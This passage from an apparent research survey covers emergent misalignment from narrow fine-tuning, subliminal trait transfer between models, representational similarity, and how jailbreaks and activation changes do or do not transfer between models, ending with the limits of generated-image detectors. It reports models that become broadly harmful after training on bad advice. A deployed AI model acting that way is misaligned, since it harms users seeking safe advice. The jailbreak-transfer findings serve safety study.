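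The experiment could have missed a shared direction because it used only linear maps and models with at most three billion weights, and because unwanted code is a poor stand-in for harmful advice. Different base models share the behaviour, and perhaps the kinds of features behind it, but nobody has yet shown that they share a direction that controls it. A later section covers attempts to move probes between models.

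### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could satisfy its training examples by giving bad advice only on medicine, but it often learns something broader. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broad solution easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the simplicity bias described earlier.

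A simplified example shows how it could happen. Let a model's tendency to give harmful advice be

tendency = b + c × m

where *m* is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Both *b* and *c* start at 0, and training on bad medical advice pushes the tendency towards 1. Because *m* is always 1 in the training data, *b* and *c* receive the same gradient and both rise to 0.5. The model now has a tendency of 0.5 on every other subject. The narrow solution, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, fits the examples equally well but requires a larger change in the weights (0² + 1² = 1, compared with 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5).

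If the training data also includes good answers on other subjects, *b* has to return to 0 and *c* rises to 1, so the harmful tendency appears only in the medical context. Dubiński and colleagues saw something close to this when they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation.

The example assumes that the model already has a general tendency for training to strengthen. Nadaf found evidence of such a tendency in Qwen2.5-14B by giving the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations lay in similar directions for four subjects, including code. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones changed nothing. However, removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the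 experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned the fault without the wider harm.

OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in a few fields without showing it any examples of harmful text, and it too became broadly misaligned. The reward for each answer was a single number, which carries little information, so the result suggests that the training strengthened something the model had already learned.

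Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of their runs on risky financial advice learned the task as well while remaining much better aligned. This search covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

The timing is harder to reconcile with this account. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became detectably misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early preserved at least 90% of the learning without significant misalignment. If the broad solution were easier, the insecure code and the misalignment should appear together. A test of 720 answers per model might have missed small early changes, but the account would still need to explain why the misalignment later grew so much.

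The effect of narrow training also varies between questions. Li and colleagues used the original model's representations to measure how close each test question was to the training questions. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness at the best-performing layers. Instructing a model to act evil produced no such pattern, which is evidence against the view that fine-tuning switches the model's persona completely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the type of task mattered more than the subject, so training on bad tutoring affected tutoring in other subjects more than it affected criticism.

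### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues use a gradient argument to explain how a teacher model can pass a liking for owls to its student through number sequences when both start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the argument.

1. The teacher acquires the trait through a small change in its weights, Δ_T, which follows the gradient that strengthens the trait.
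2. This change also slightly alters the teacher's output on unrelated prompts. If the matrix *J* records how each of those outputs responds to each weight, the outputs change by about *J*Δ_T.
3. The student starts without the change and trains to reproduce the altered outputs. With a small step size η, a gradient step on the squared difference changes its weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

4. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

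Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the altered outputs differ at all from the originals, the student moves partly in the direction that strengthens the trait, even if the prompts don't mention the trait.

Suppose the teacher and student each have only two weights. Raising the first by 1 strengthens the trait by 3 and raises the number output by 1. Raising the second by 1 strengthens the trait by 1 and raises the number output by 2. The teacher's weights change by (0.3, 0.1), which raises its number output by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1), which strengthens the trait by 3 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25.

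A student from a different base might have number output that responds to its weights in the same way, but a trait that responds by 1 and −1. The same step changes its trait by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. This student has learned the numbers but not the trait, because its weights don't link the two as the teacher's do.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced this link inside language models. Instructing the teacher model to favour an animal had much the same effect as adding one direction to its activations, and the student learned a similar direction from the teacher's numbers. Directions that helped a model predict its own number sequences helped much less reliably with another model's. An Olmo model's directions even made a Qwen model's numbers harder to predict.

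### How much ancestry the effect needs

The gradient argument shows that shared weights are sufficient under its assumptions, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether they are, using small Pythia models pretrained on the same text with different starting weights and data order. They measured how much the student's probability of naming the chosen animal rose compared with a matched control. The last column covers only students whose probability exceeded that of every control.

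| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trained base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Common ancestry is therefore not necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without it. Starting weights had some effect here, unlike in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, but sharing the trained model mattered much more. A few unrelated pairs showed large effects, with a maximum rise of 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

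Preferences for particular animals transferred between models more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. They transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some from different families. But those probabilities can contain direct information about the preferred animal, even if the text never mentions it. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained in one test between Pythia models of different sizes. Much of this transfer probably relies on meanings that the models share, so it is a poor test of ancestry.

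A skill can also pass between models that share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters by learning from a more skilled teacher with the same base. It reached 59.8% accuracy in one set-up, compared with 26.6% for a control. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%. The Nemotron model was able to learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

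Tang and colleagues also produced subliminal learning in a Pythia model by adjusting all the weights, contrary to the earlier finding about LoRA. A failed transfer remains hard to interpret, because the result can depend on the system prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

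Number sequences pass on a trait mainly between models that share a base. If the transfer relied on structure common to all networks, it should work for any student able to learn the trait, so it seems to exploit accidental links that a fine-tuned model inherits from its base. Emergent misalignment is different because the same harmful examples can affect models from several families. These models can all interpret the bad advice, so they don't need a common base to learn from it.

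Many of those examples were written by language models, so some of the misalignment could have passed subliminally from those models. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues trained on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, which suggests that it doesn't depend on hidden signals from a teacher model. The most upvoted answers also caused some, so part of the change may come from fine-tuning on a narrow subject rather than from the bad advice.

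## Whether networks that behave alike represent inputs alike

Narrow training can misalign language models from several developers, but researchers have not found an internal direction that controls the behaviour in all of them. This and other shared behaviours raise the question of whether networks that behave alike also represent their inputs alike. The best-known reason to expect that they do is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which four researchers at MIT published in 2024.

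### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks are converging on a single representation as they become larger and more capable, whatever their design, training objective or data, and that this representation is a statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events.

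*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* supports this with two comparisons based on neighbour overlap. In the first, 78 image models processed photographs of places. Models that performed well on many other tasks represented the photographs similarly, while the representations of weaker models varied more. The second comparison gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and their captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining difference is noise or real disagreement.

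The paper also cites experiments in "model stitching", which do not depend on a similarity score. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connection, which they train so that the combination performs well. This worked even for two image networks trained on different datasets, though early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

There is also a mathematical argument for why a text model and an image model could agree. It imagines a world in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Some training methods teach a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

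log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose gulls and boats each appear in 10% of moments, and appear together in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%. Their similarity is then log(0.04 / 0.01), or about 1.4. It would be 0 if they were unrelated. Pictures of these moments and sentences about them give the same percentages, so both networks learn the same similarities. In a test with colours, counts of which colours occur together in photographs and models of which words occur together in text both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive.

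The argument does not strictly hold when pictures and sentences carry different information. For example, a sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't express a belief in free speech. Consistent with this, the researchers found that more detailed captions increased the overlap.

They propose three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to solve many tasks. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. Simplicity bias then favours the simplest remaining solutions. They argue for these causes but don't test them separately, and they acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware could also make models more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because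 a representation also depends on the inputs used to test it.

### High scores for unrelated networks

Many studies measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead of neighbour overlap. CKA subtracts each activation's average over the inputs, tabulates how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables. It compares the whole arrangement of inputs at once, and a score of 1 means the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size.

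CKA is one of the measures that give wider networks higher scores, especially when the test set is small. If two networks' activations were independent random numbers, their CKA would be roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of activations per network and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 activations and 0.8 for 4,096. The inflation is smaller in real networks, whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width, and is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

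Gröger and colleagues turned the shuffling test described earlier into a correction that works for any measure:

1. Calculate the score *s* for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the pairing, in the same way for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation. Do this many times, say 200.
3. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together. The threshold *t* is the score 95% of the way up, which is the 191st of 201.
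4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

If CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 changes much less, to 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14. Unrelated networks have a calibrated score above 0 at most 5% of the time.

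Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of Wikipedia pictures and captions using 204 pairs of models. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

More capable models therefore agree more about which inputs are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements are converging. A version of CKA that counts mainly very similar inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models don't seem to agree about how close the neighbours are either. Gröger and colleagues call their claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than a claim that overall arrangements converge, because networks can share neighbours without sharing an overall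 arrangement, while identical arrangements must have the same neighbours. The correlations measure how similarity changes with ability, so they don't show that the overall arrangements have nothing in common.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and Koepke and colleagues object that agreement at this level may only show that both models group cars with cars. They kept the same 1,024 inputs as starting points but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million picture-caption pairs. The overlap remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% instead. In a large collection, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption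 about the same make of car.

Choosing the same ten neighbours out of 15 million is a very strict test, so the drop means little without a comparison. When both models were image models or both were language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, but they also included the image models DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained by different methods. The test can therefore detect fine agreement where it exists.

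Short captions explain only part of the gap between image and language models. When Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to help write longer captions for ImageNet photographs, agreement between the two kinds of model improved up to about 100 to 250 words and then levelled off. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image models when measured with CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions, but only 51–58% when measured by comparing the full ranking of distances.

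The rise in similarity with ability may also have slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend with ability measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks of text prediction and common sense, so the result depends on how one measures ability.

Language models' representations are also more alike in broad structure than in detail. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) ranked the distances between sentences in each of 16 models and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's nearest 0.5%. Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation weakens when the distances cover a narrow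 range.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that neighbours agree and overall arrangements do not. Gröger and colleagues asked how agreement between image and language models changes with ability, whereas Wu and Khosla compared near and distant sentences within each pair of language models. The studies also used different measures, which can give different results because two models can choose the same ten neighbours and still rank their distances differently.

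To test which distinctions the models share, Wu and Khosla compared one model's representations of normal sentences with another's representations of altered ones. Swapping who did what, such as changing "the president advised the doctor" to "the doctor advised the president", hardly changed the correlation. Agreement on these sentences must therefore depend mostly on the words they contain. Adding or removing a negation cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18, and scrambling the word order cut it from 0.47 to 0.22.

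The correlation was 0.31 even when both models received the same lists of made-up words. This is hard to attribute to a common model of the world, but it could arise if both models process letter patterns in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection that some of the reported alignment may reflect accidental correlations, and that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for deciding what a representation is about.

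### More alike on problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models generally represented problems more similarly when most of the models failed them than when most solved them. One might expect the opposite if models were converging on an accurate picture of the world. The study tested 16 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, though most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways.

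These CKA scores are probably too high, because they are uncalibrated and come from only about 200 problems per group, while the models have well over a thousand activations per layer. This bias is less likely to explain the difference between hard and easy problems, since the groups were of similar size and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584). Different mixtures of subjects in the two groups could still explain it, although science problems alone gave the same result. For common-sense problems, the difference was negligible.

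Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but reason about it differently. That is plausible, but they also report a score of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Their comparison with untrained models is a more serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612, and neighbour overlap again differed in the same direction. If this is right, some of the similarity between trained models comes from their common design. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* used a different measure and found much less similarity between untrained language models, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

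### Changed inputs and changed activations

Two networks can behave identically and still have very different activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. Take a network with the output

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for input *x*, and *w* is the readout, the weights that turn activations into an output. A second network can hold the same information in a different form, related to the first by an invertible matrix *Q*:

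φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w₂ = Qᵀw

The second network's output is w · QQ⁻¹φ(x), which equals f(x). The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, so altering an input causes the same errors in both.

Now suppose that someone adds the same change δ directly to the activations of both networks. The first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. These are equal for every δ only if

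wᵀQ = wᵀ

In other words, *Q* has to preserve the readout direction.

For example, suppose the first network has activations (3, 5) and outputs the first number. The second network stores the numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 3), and outputs the second number, so both output 3. An altered input that changes the first network's activations to (−1, 5) changes the second network's to (5, −1), so both output −1. But adding (−4, 0) directly to the activations gives (−1, 5) in the first network and (1, 3) in the second, so the first outputs −1 while the second still outputs 3.

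Gupta and colleagues also calculated what happens when *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions. For the most harmful change of a given length, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. This share is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about

√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.012. The chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

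The result for inputs is almost true by definition, because it assumes that the networks agree on every input. Real networks agree on most ordinary inputs but not on every altered one, so some adversarial examples fail to transfer. The result for activations has wider consequences, because rotating a network's activations doesn't change its CKA or neighbour overlap with another network. Two networks could score a perfect 1 on both measures and still respond quite differently to the same change in their activations.

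### What transferred in practice

Gupta and colleagues tested these predictions on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to images that fooled one network usually fooled the others almost as often. Changes to activations could be just as effective on the original network, but they rarely worked on the others. Changes to first-layer activations sometimes did, possibly because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

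Similarly, in language models, changes to one model's activations mostly did not make unrelated models give more harmful answers, although some text jailbreaks do carry over between models. The changes did carry over between 13 versions of one Llama model, saved while the researchers fine-tuned it on three datasets. The effect varied a lot between attempts even on the original model, which limits how precisely success rates can be compared.

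The versions fine-tuned from a common base had nearly the same activations for the same text, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. For models from different developers, the average was below 0.05, but their CKA scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Those scores came from only 100 prompts and were not calibrated. A high CKA score is therefore a poor guide to whether a change in activations will carry over from one model to another. Models with a common base can share coordinates as well as an arrangement of inputs.

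In 2024, two research groups independently found that image-based jailbreaks did not transfer between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. This was puzzling because altered inputs often transfer between networks. Many of these models connect an image network to a language model through an adapter, a small network that turns the image network's output into activations for the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the models they compared had similar representations of the same pictures immediately after the adapter. The same change to a picture therefore changes each language model's activations differently.

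Their other tests support this explanation. Text jailbreaks, which bypass the adapter, did transfer between 16 such models, though the success rate on a new model ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while the choice of image network hardly mattered. Changes to the activations after the adapter also transferred, unlike changes to the picture.

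The mathematical result doesn't strictly cover this case, because two models that computed the same function would respond identically to a changed picture. The failures show that the models compute different functions on such pictures, plausibly because their adapters were trained separately. But one of the 2024 studies also found no transfer between models that process pictures and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that those models also represent images differently, but did not test this.

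### Whether robust networks are more alike

Ordinary image classifiers may differ partly because they rely on different faint patterns. Adversarial training reduces this reliance, so it could make networks more alike. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* by altering images to make one network give a chosen wrong answer, then measuring how often a second network gave the same answer. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of shared features than an arbitrary mistake. Images altered to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 produced the chosen answer 3.9% of the time in a vision transformer and 0.4% in CLIP. With a ResNet-50 trained to resist very small changes, the rates rose to 33.4% and 11.2%.

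Beyond a certain point, making the ResNet-50 more robust reduced transfer to ordinary convolutional networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. In their view, a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, even though the ordinary networks share much less with one another. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) used a different test and found a related effect, that networks with different designs tended to be insensitive to the same changes in an image after adversarial training.

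A 2022 paper by Jones, Springer and others proposed that robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations regardless of their design. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with four measures of similarity on three datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only a measure of shared neighbours rose significantly with robustness.

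On ordinary images, robust networks agreed with each other's predictions less often than standard networks did. Robust networks are also less accurate, which allows more disagreement, and the raw agreement rate does not correct for this. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the output layers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, accuracy fell but agreement rose above the level of the standard networks. The original output layers had apparently used similar representations in different ways.

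Agreement did rise with robustness on a set of altered pictures. Klabunde and colleagues changed each picture until one network represented it almost like a picture of something else, which mainly adds the features that this network uses. Another robust network was fairly likely to recognise the same features. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on similar features of an image, even if they don't always reach the same answer.

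### Translating activations between models

Unrelated networks use different coordinates, so one could try to translate one network's activations into another's. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) trained a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. After adjusting for size, the translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

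| Activations at one layer of the larger model | Responses that contained the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own, removed and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated addition | 9.3% |
| Partly replaced by translated ones | 4.9% |
| Fully replaced by translated ones of the right size | 0.8% |
| Replaced by translated ones from another question | 0.6% |

The small addition raised the score by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 1.26, so there is no evidence of a benefit. Full replacement with translated activations ruined the answers, and it hardly mattered whether those activations came from the right question. Putting the model's own activations back caused no harm, which rules out a fault in the insertion method.

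The lack of a benefit is not very surprising, because both models had received the same question and context, so the smaller one had little to add, and Zhang and Xin scaled the addition to only 0.01. The damage from full replacement is more informative. Even a cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves an error about a quarter as long as the activation, because √(1 − 0.97²) is about 0.24. Later layers may depend on the details that this error changes.

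Model stitching has succeeded where this translation failed, perhaps because researchers train the stitching connection to make the combined network perform well, whereas Zhang and Xin trained theirs only to match activations. They suggest that future work should train the connection to be useful to the receiving model. They tested one pair of small models at one layer, on a task that the larger model nearly always failed, so stronger models might give a different result.

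### From shared behaviour to shared internals

Shared behaviour is better evidence about how networks group inputs than about the activations that produce those groupings. When two networks make the same unusual mistakes on many varied inputs, they probably share some broad categories, and an input that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other. The link between similar representations and jailbreak transfer is consistent with this, since a jailbreak is also an input. But the two networks may differ in their finer distinctions, and their final layers may use similar representations differently. Common ancestry is a much stronger reason than common behaviour to expect the coordinates of their activations to match.

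This difference affects whether a detector built for one model works on others. A detector that examines only text or images can work on several models if their outputs share the same telltale patterns. A probe depends on directions in one network's activations, so it generally needs a translation before it can work on an unrelated network. One option is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, because rotating the activations leaves those similarities unchanged. The Pythia result is a reason to judge any translation by how well the probe works on the new model rather than by how closely the activations match.

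## Detectors of machine-made images and text, tested on unseen generators

Detectors that rely only on the traces generators leave in their images or text have transferred between quite different generators, but later failed when the generators' designs changed.

### Training on a single generator

In 2019 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. Detectors trained on one GAN's images usually did badly on another's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, got much better results with an ordinary classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish 360,000 images they made with ProGAN, a GAN with a simple convolutional design, from 360,000 real photographs of the same kinds of scene and object.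 They then tested it on ten other convolutional generators, some of which were not GANs.

The table gives average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the detector's scores. Random guessing would give 50% here. The columns differ in how often the researchers blurred or compressed the training images.

| Generator | Never | Each with a 10% chance | Each with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
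| StyleGAN | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| BigGAN | 72.2% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| GauGAN | 67.0% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| SAN (enlarges photographs) | 93.6% | 70.5% | 63.9% |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2% | 89.0% | 66.3% |
| Average of all eleven, with ProGAN | 90.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |

Blur and compression remove fine detail, which probably forces the detector to learn traces that don't depend on ProGAN's fine detail. This greatly improved detection of GauGAN images but worsened detection of SAN images, which differ from real ones only in their fine detail. Detection also got worse for DeepFake images, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why. Making the training pictures more varied, with 16 kinds of object or scene instead of two, raised the average from 81.3% to 91.4%.

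Wang and colleagues built their detector before StyleGAN2 came out, and it scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2 images without any changes. They expected it to keep working on new generators only as long as those generators used "similar underlying building blocks".

### How upsampling leaves a trace

One such building block is upsampling. A convolutional generator typically starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it several times. A common method inserts a zero after every number, then applies a filter to fill the gaps. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, worked out how this affects an image's frequency spectrum, which records how strongly waves of each frequency contribute to it. For a row of *N* numbers *x*(0), *x*(1) and so on, the component that completes *k* waves across the row is

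X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

Inserting zeros doubles the length to 2*N* and moves *x*(*n*) to position 2*n*. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new component is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k)

The exponential repeats every *N* frequencies, so X′(k + N) equals X(k) as well. The small row's whole spectrum therefore appears a second time, at high frequencies where it doesn't belong.

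For example, four pixels with the values 5, 4, 3 and 4 form one gentle wave around an average of 4. The table shows three ways to stretch them to eight pixels, with the strength of each component.

| Method | Pixels | 0 waves | 1 wave | 2 waves | 3 waves | 4 waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert zeros | 5, 0, 4, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Copy each pixel | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 32 | 3.7 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
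| Draw the true wave | 5, 4.7, 4, 3.3, 3, 3.3, 4, 4.7 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros create a component at four waves as strong as the row's overall brightness. Copying pixels, another common method, removes that component but leaves a weak one at three waves. In a picture this happens both across and down, so the unwanted components form a regular grid in the spectrum. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height, which they attribute to two successive upsampling steps.

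The generator's later filters could remove these copies, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, so they are common. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) argues that the usual three-pixel-wide filters are too small to correct such a broad band of frequencies. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that filters can learn to correct the spectrum if the training objective penalises errors in it.

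There is good evidence that upsampling leaves traces in GAN images that detectors can use. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) compared four GAN designs trained on the same photographs of dogs and often saw grid-like patterns. They then trained StyleGAN three times with different upsampling methods, and smoother methods left weaker patterns. Zhang and colleagues built a detector without using any GAN's images. They passed real photographs of horses through a network with the same kind of upsampling, then trained a classifier to distinguish the spectra of the processed photographs from those of the originals. It averaged 94.0% accuracy across 14 subjects on images from CycleGAN, a widely used GAN.

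Generated images probably share traces other than those left by upsampling. Wang and colleagues saw relatively few periodic patterns in the spectra of ProGAN and BigGAN images, and their detector still ranked ProGAN's images perfectly after blurring.

### When diffusion models replaced GANs

Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested the ProGAN-trained detector on two diffusion models and on a small open version of DALL-E, which builds a picture piece by piece.

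| Generator | Real photographs labelled correctly | Generated images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open version) | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector labelled almost everything from the newer generators as real. The spectra of the diffusion models' images lacked the repeated pattern found in those of GAN images. Ojha and colleagues infer that the detector had learned only to check for GAN traces, and that "real" had become a "sink" class for any image without them. This is an example of shortcut learning, because checking for one trace was enough to classify the training images and the network could do well in training without learning what photographs have in common.

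A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. When Ojha and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best threshold, accuracy on latent diffusion images rose only from about 51% to 61–63%.

Their remedy was to use a network that had never learned to separate real images from generated ones. They took the image half of CLIP, left its weights unchanged, and recorded its activations for ProGAN's images and for real photographs. A new image received the label of its nearest neighbour:

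generated, if (distance to nearest generated image) < (distance to nearest real image)

On diffusion and DALL-E images, a probe on the same activations averaged about 82% accuracy, compared with 82–84% for nearest neighbours and 53–58% for networks trained in full. Ojha and colleagues reason that CLIP's activations still describe many properties of an image, so a classifier using them doesn't label an image real just because it lacks GAN traces.

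Training all of CLIP's weights on the task brought the sink problem back. Activations from networks trained on ImageNet also transferred much less well, perhaps because ImageNet's pictures are less varied. The method worked in the other direction too. A probe trained on latent diffusion images reached an average precision of 97.3% on GANs, against 60.2% for a fully trained network. GANs and early diffusion models must therefore have had something in common that CLIP's activations captured, though nobody had identified it.

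### Image detectors in 2026

That common trace has not carried over reliably to current generators. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, with matching real photographs. Most of the 15 released detectors they tried performed close to chance. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest and on a separate collection, DailyBench. The table shows the methods of Wang and Ojha. The released versions had apparently learned from images made by both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early latent diffusion model.

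| Share labelled correctly | Wang: real | Wang: generated | Ojha: real | Ojha: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released, on AIGI-26 | 96.2% | 9.4% | 54.8% | 50.9% |
| Retrained, on AIGI-26 | 83.1% | 86.6% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Retrained, on DailyBench | 48.8% | 83.5% | 14.2% | 91.6% |

Wang's released detector still labels most generated images real, while Ojha's is close to guessing. Retraining helps both, so both designs can find traces in current images. But the retrained Ojha detector labels nearly everything in DailyBench as generated. The sink class can evidently be either real or generated, and much of the loss comes from unfamiliar photographs rather than unfamiliar generators. Even the best detector in the comparison, Ding and colleagues' own, fell from 88.5% accuracy to 69.8% on DailyBench.

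Accuracy fell similarly in other tests. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the released detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on the older GPT-Image-1.5, so newer generators aren't always harder to detect. *SciFigDetect* (2026) trained a detector on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana. Its accuracy was 97.57% on new figures from Nano Banana and 28.40% on figures from a GPT model.

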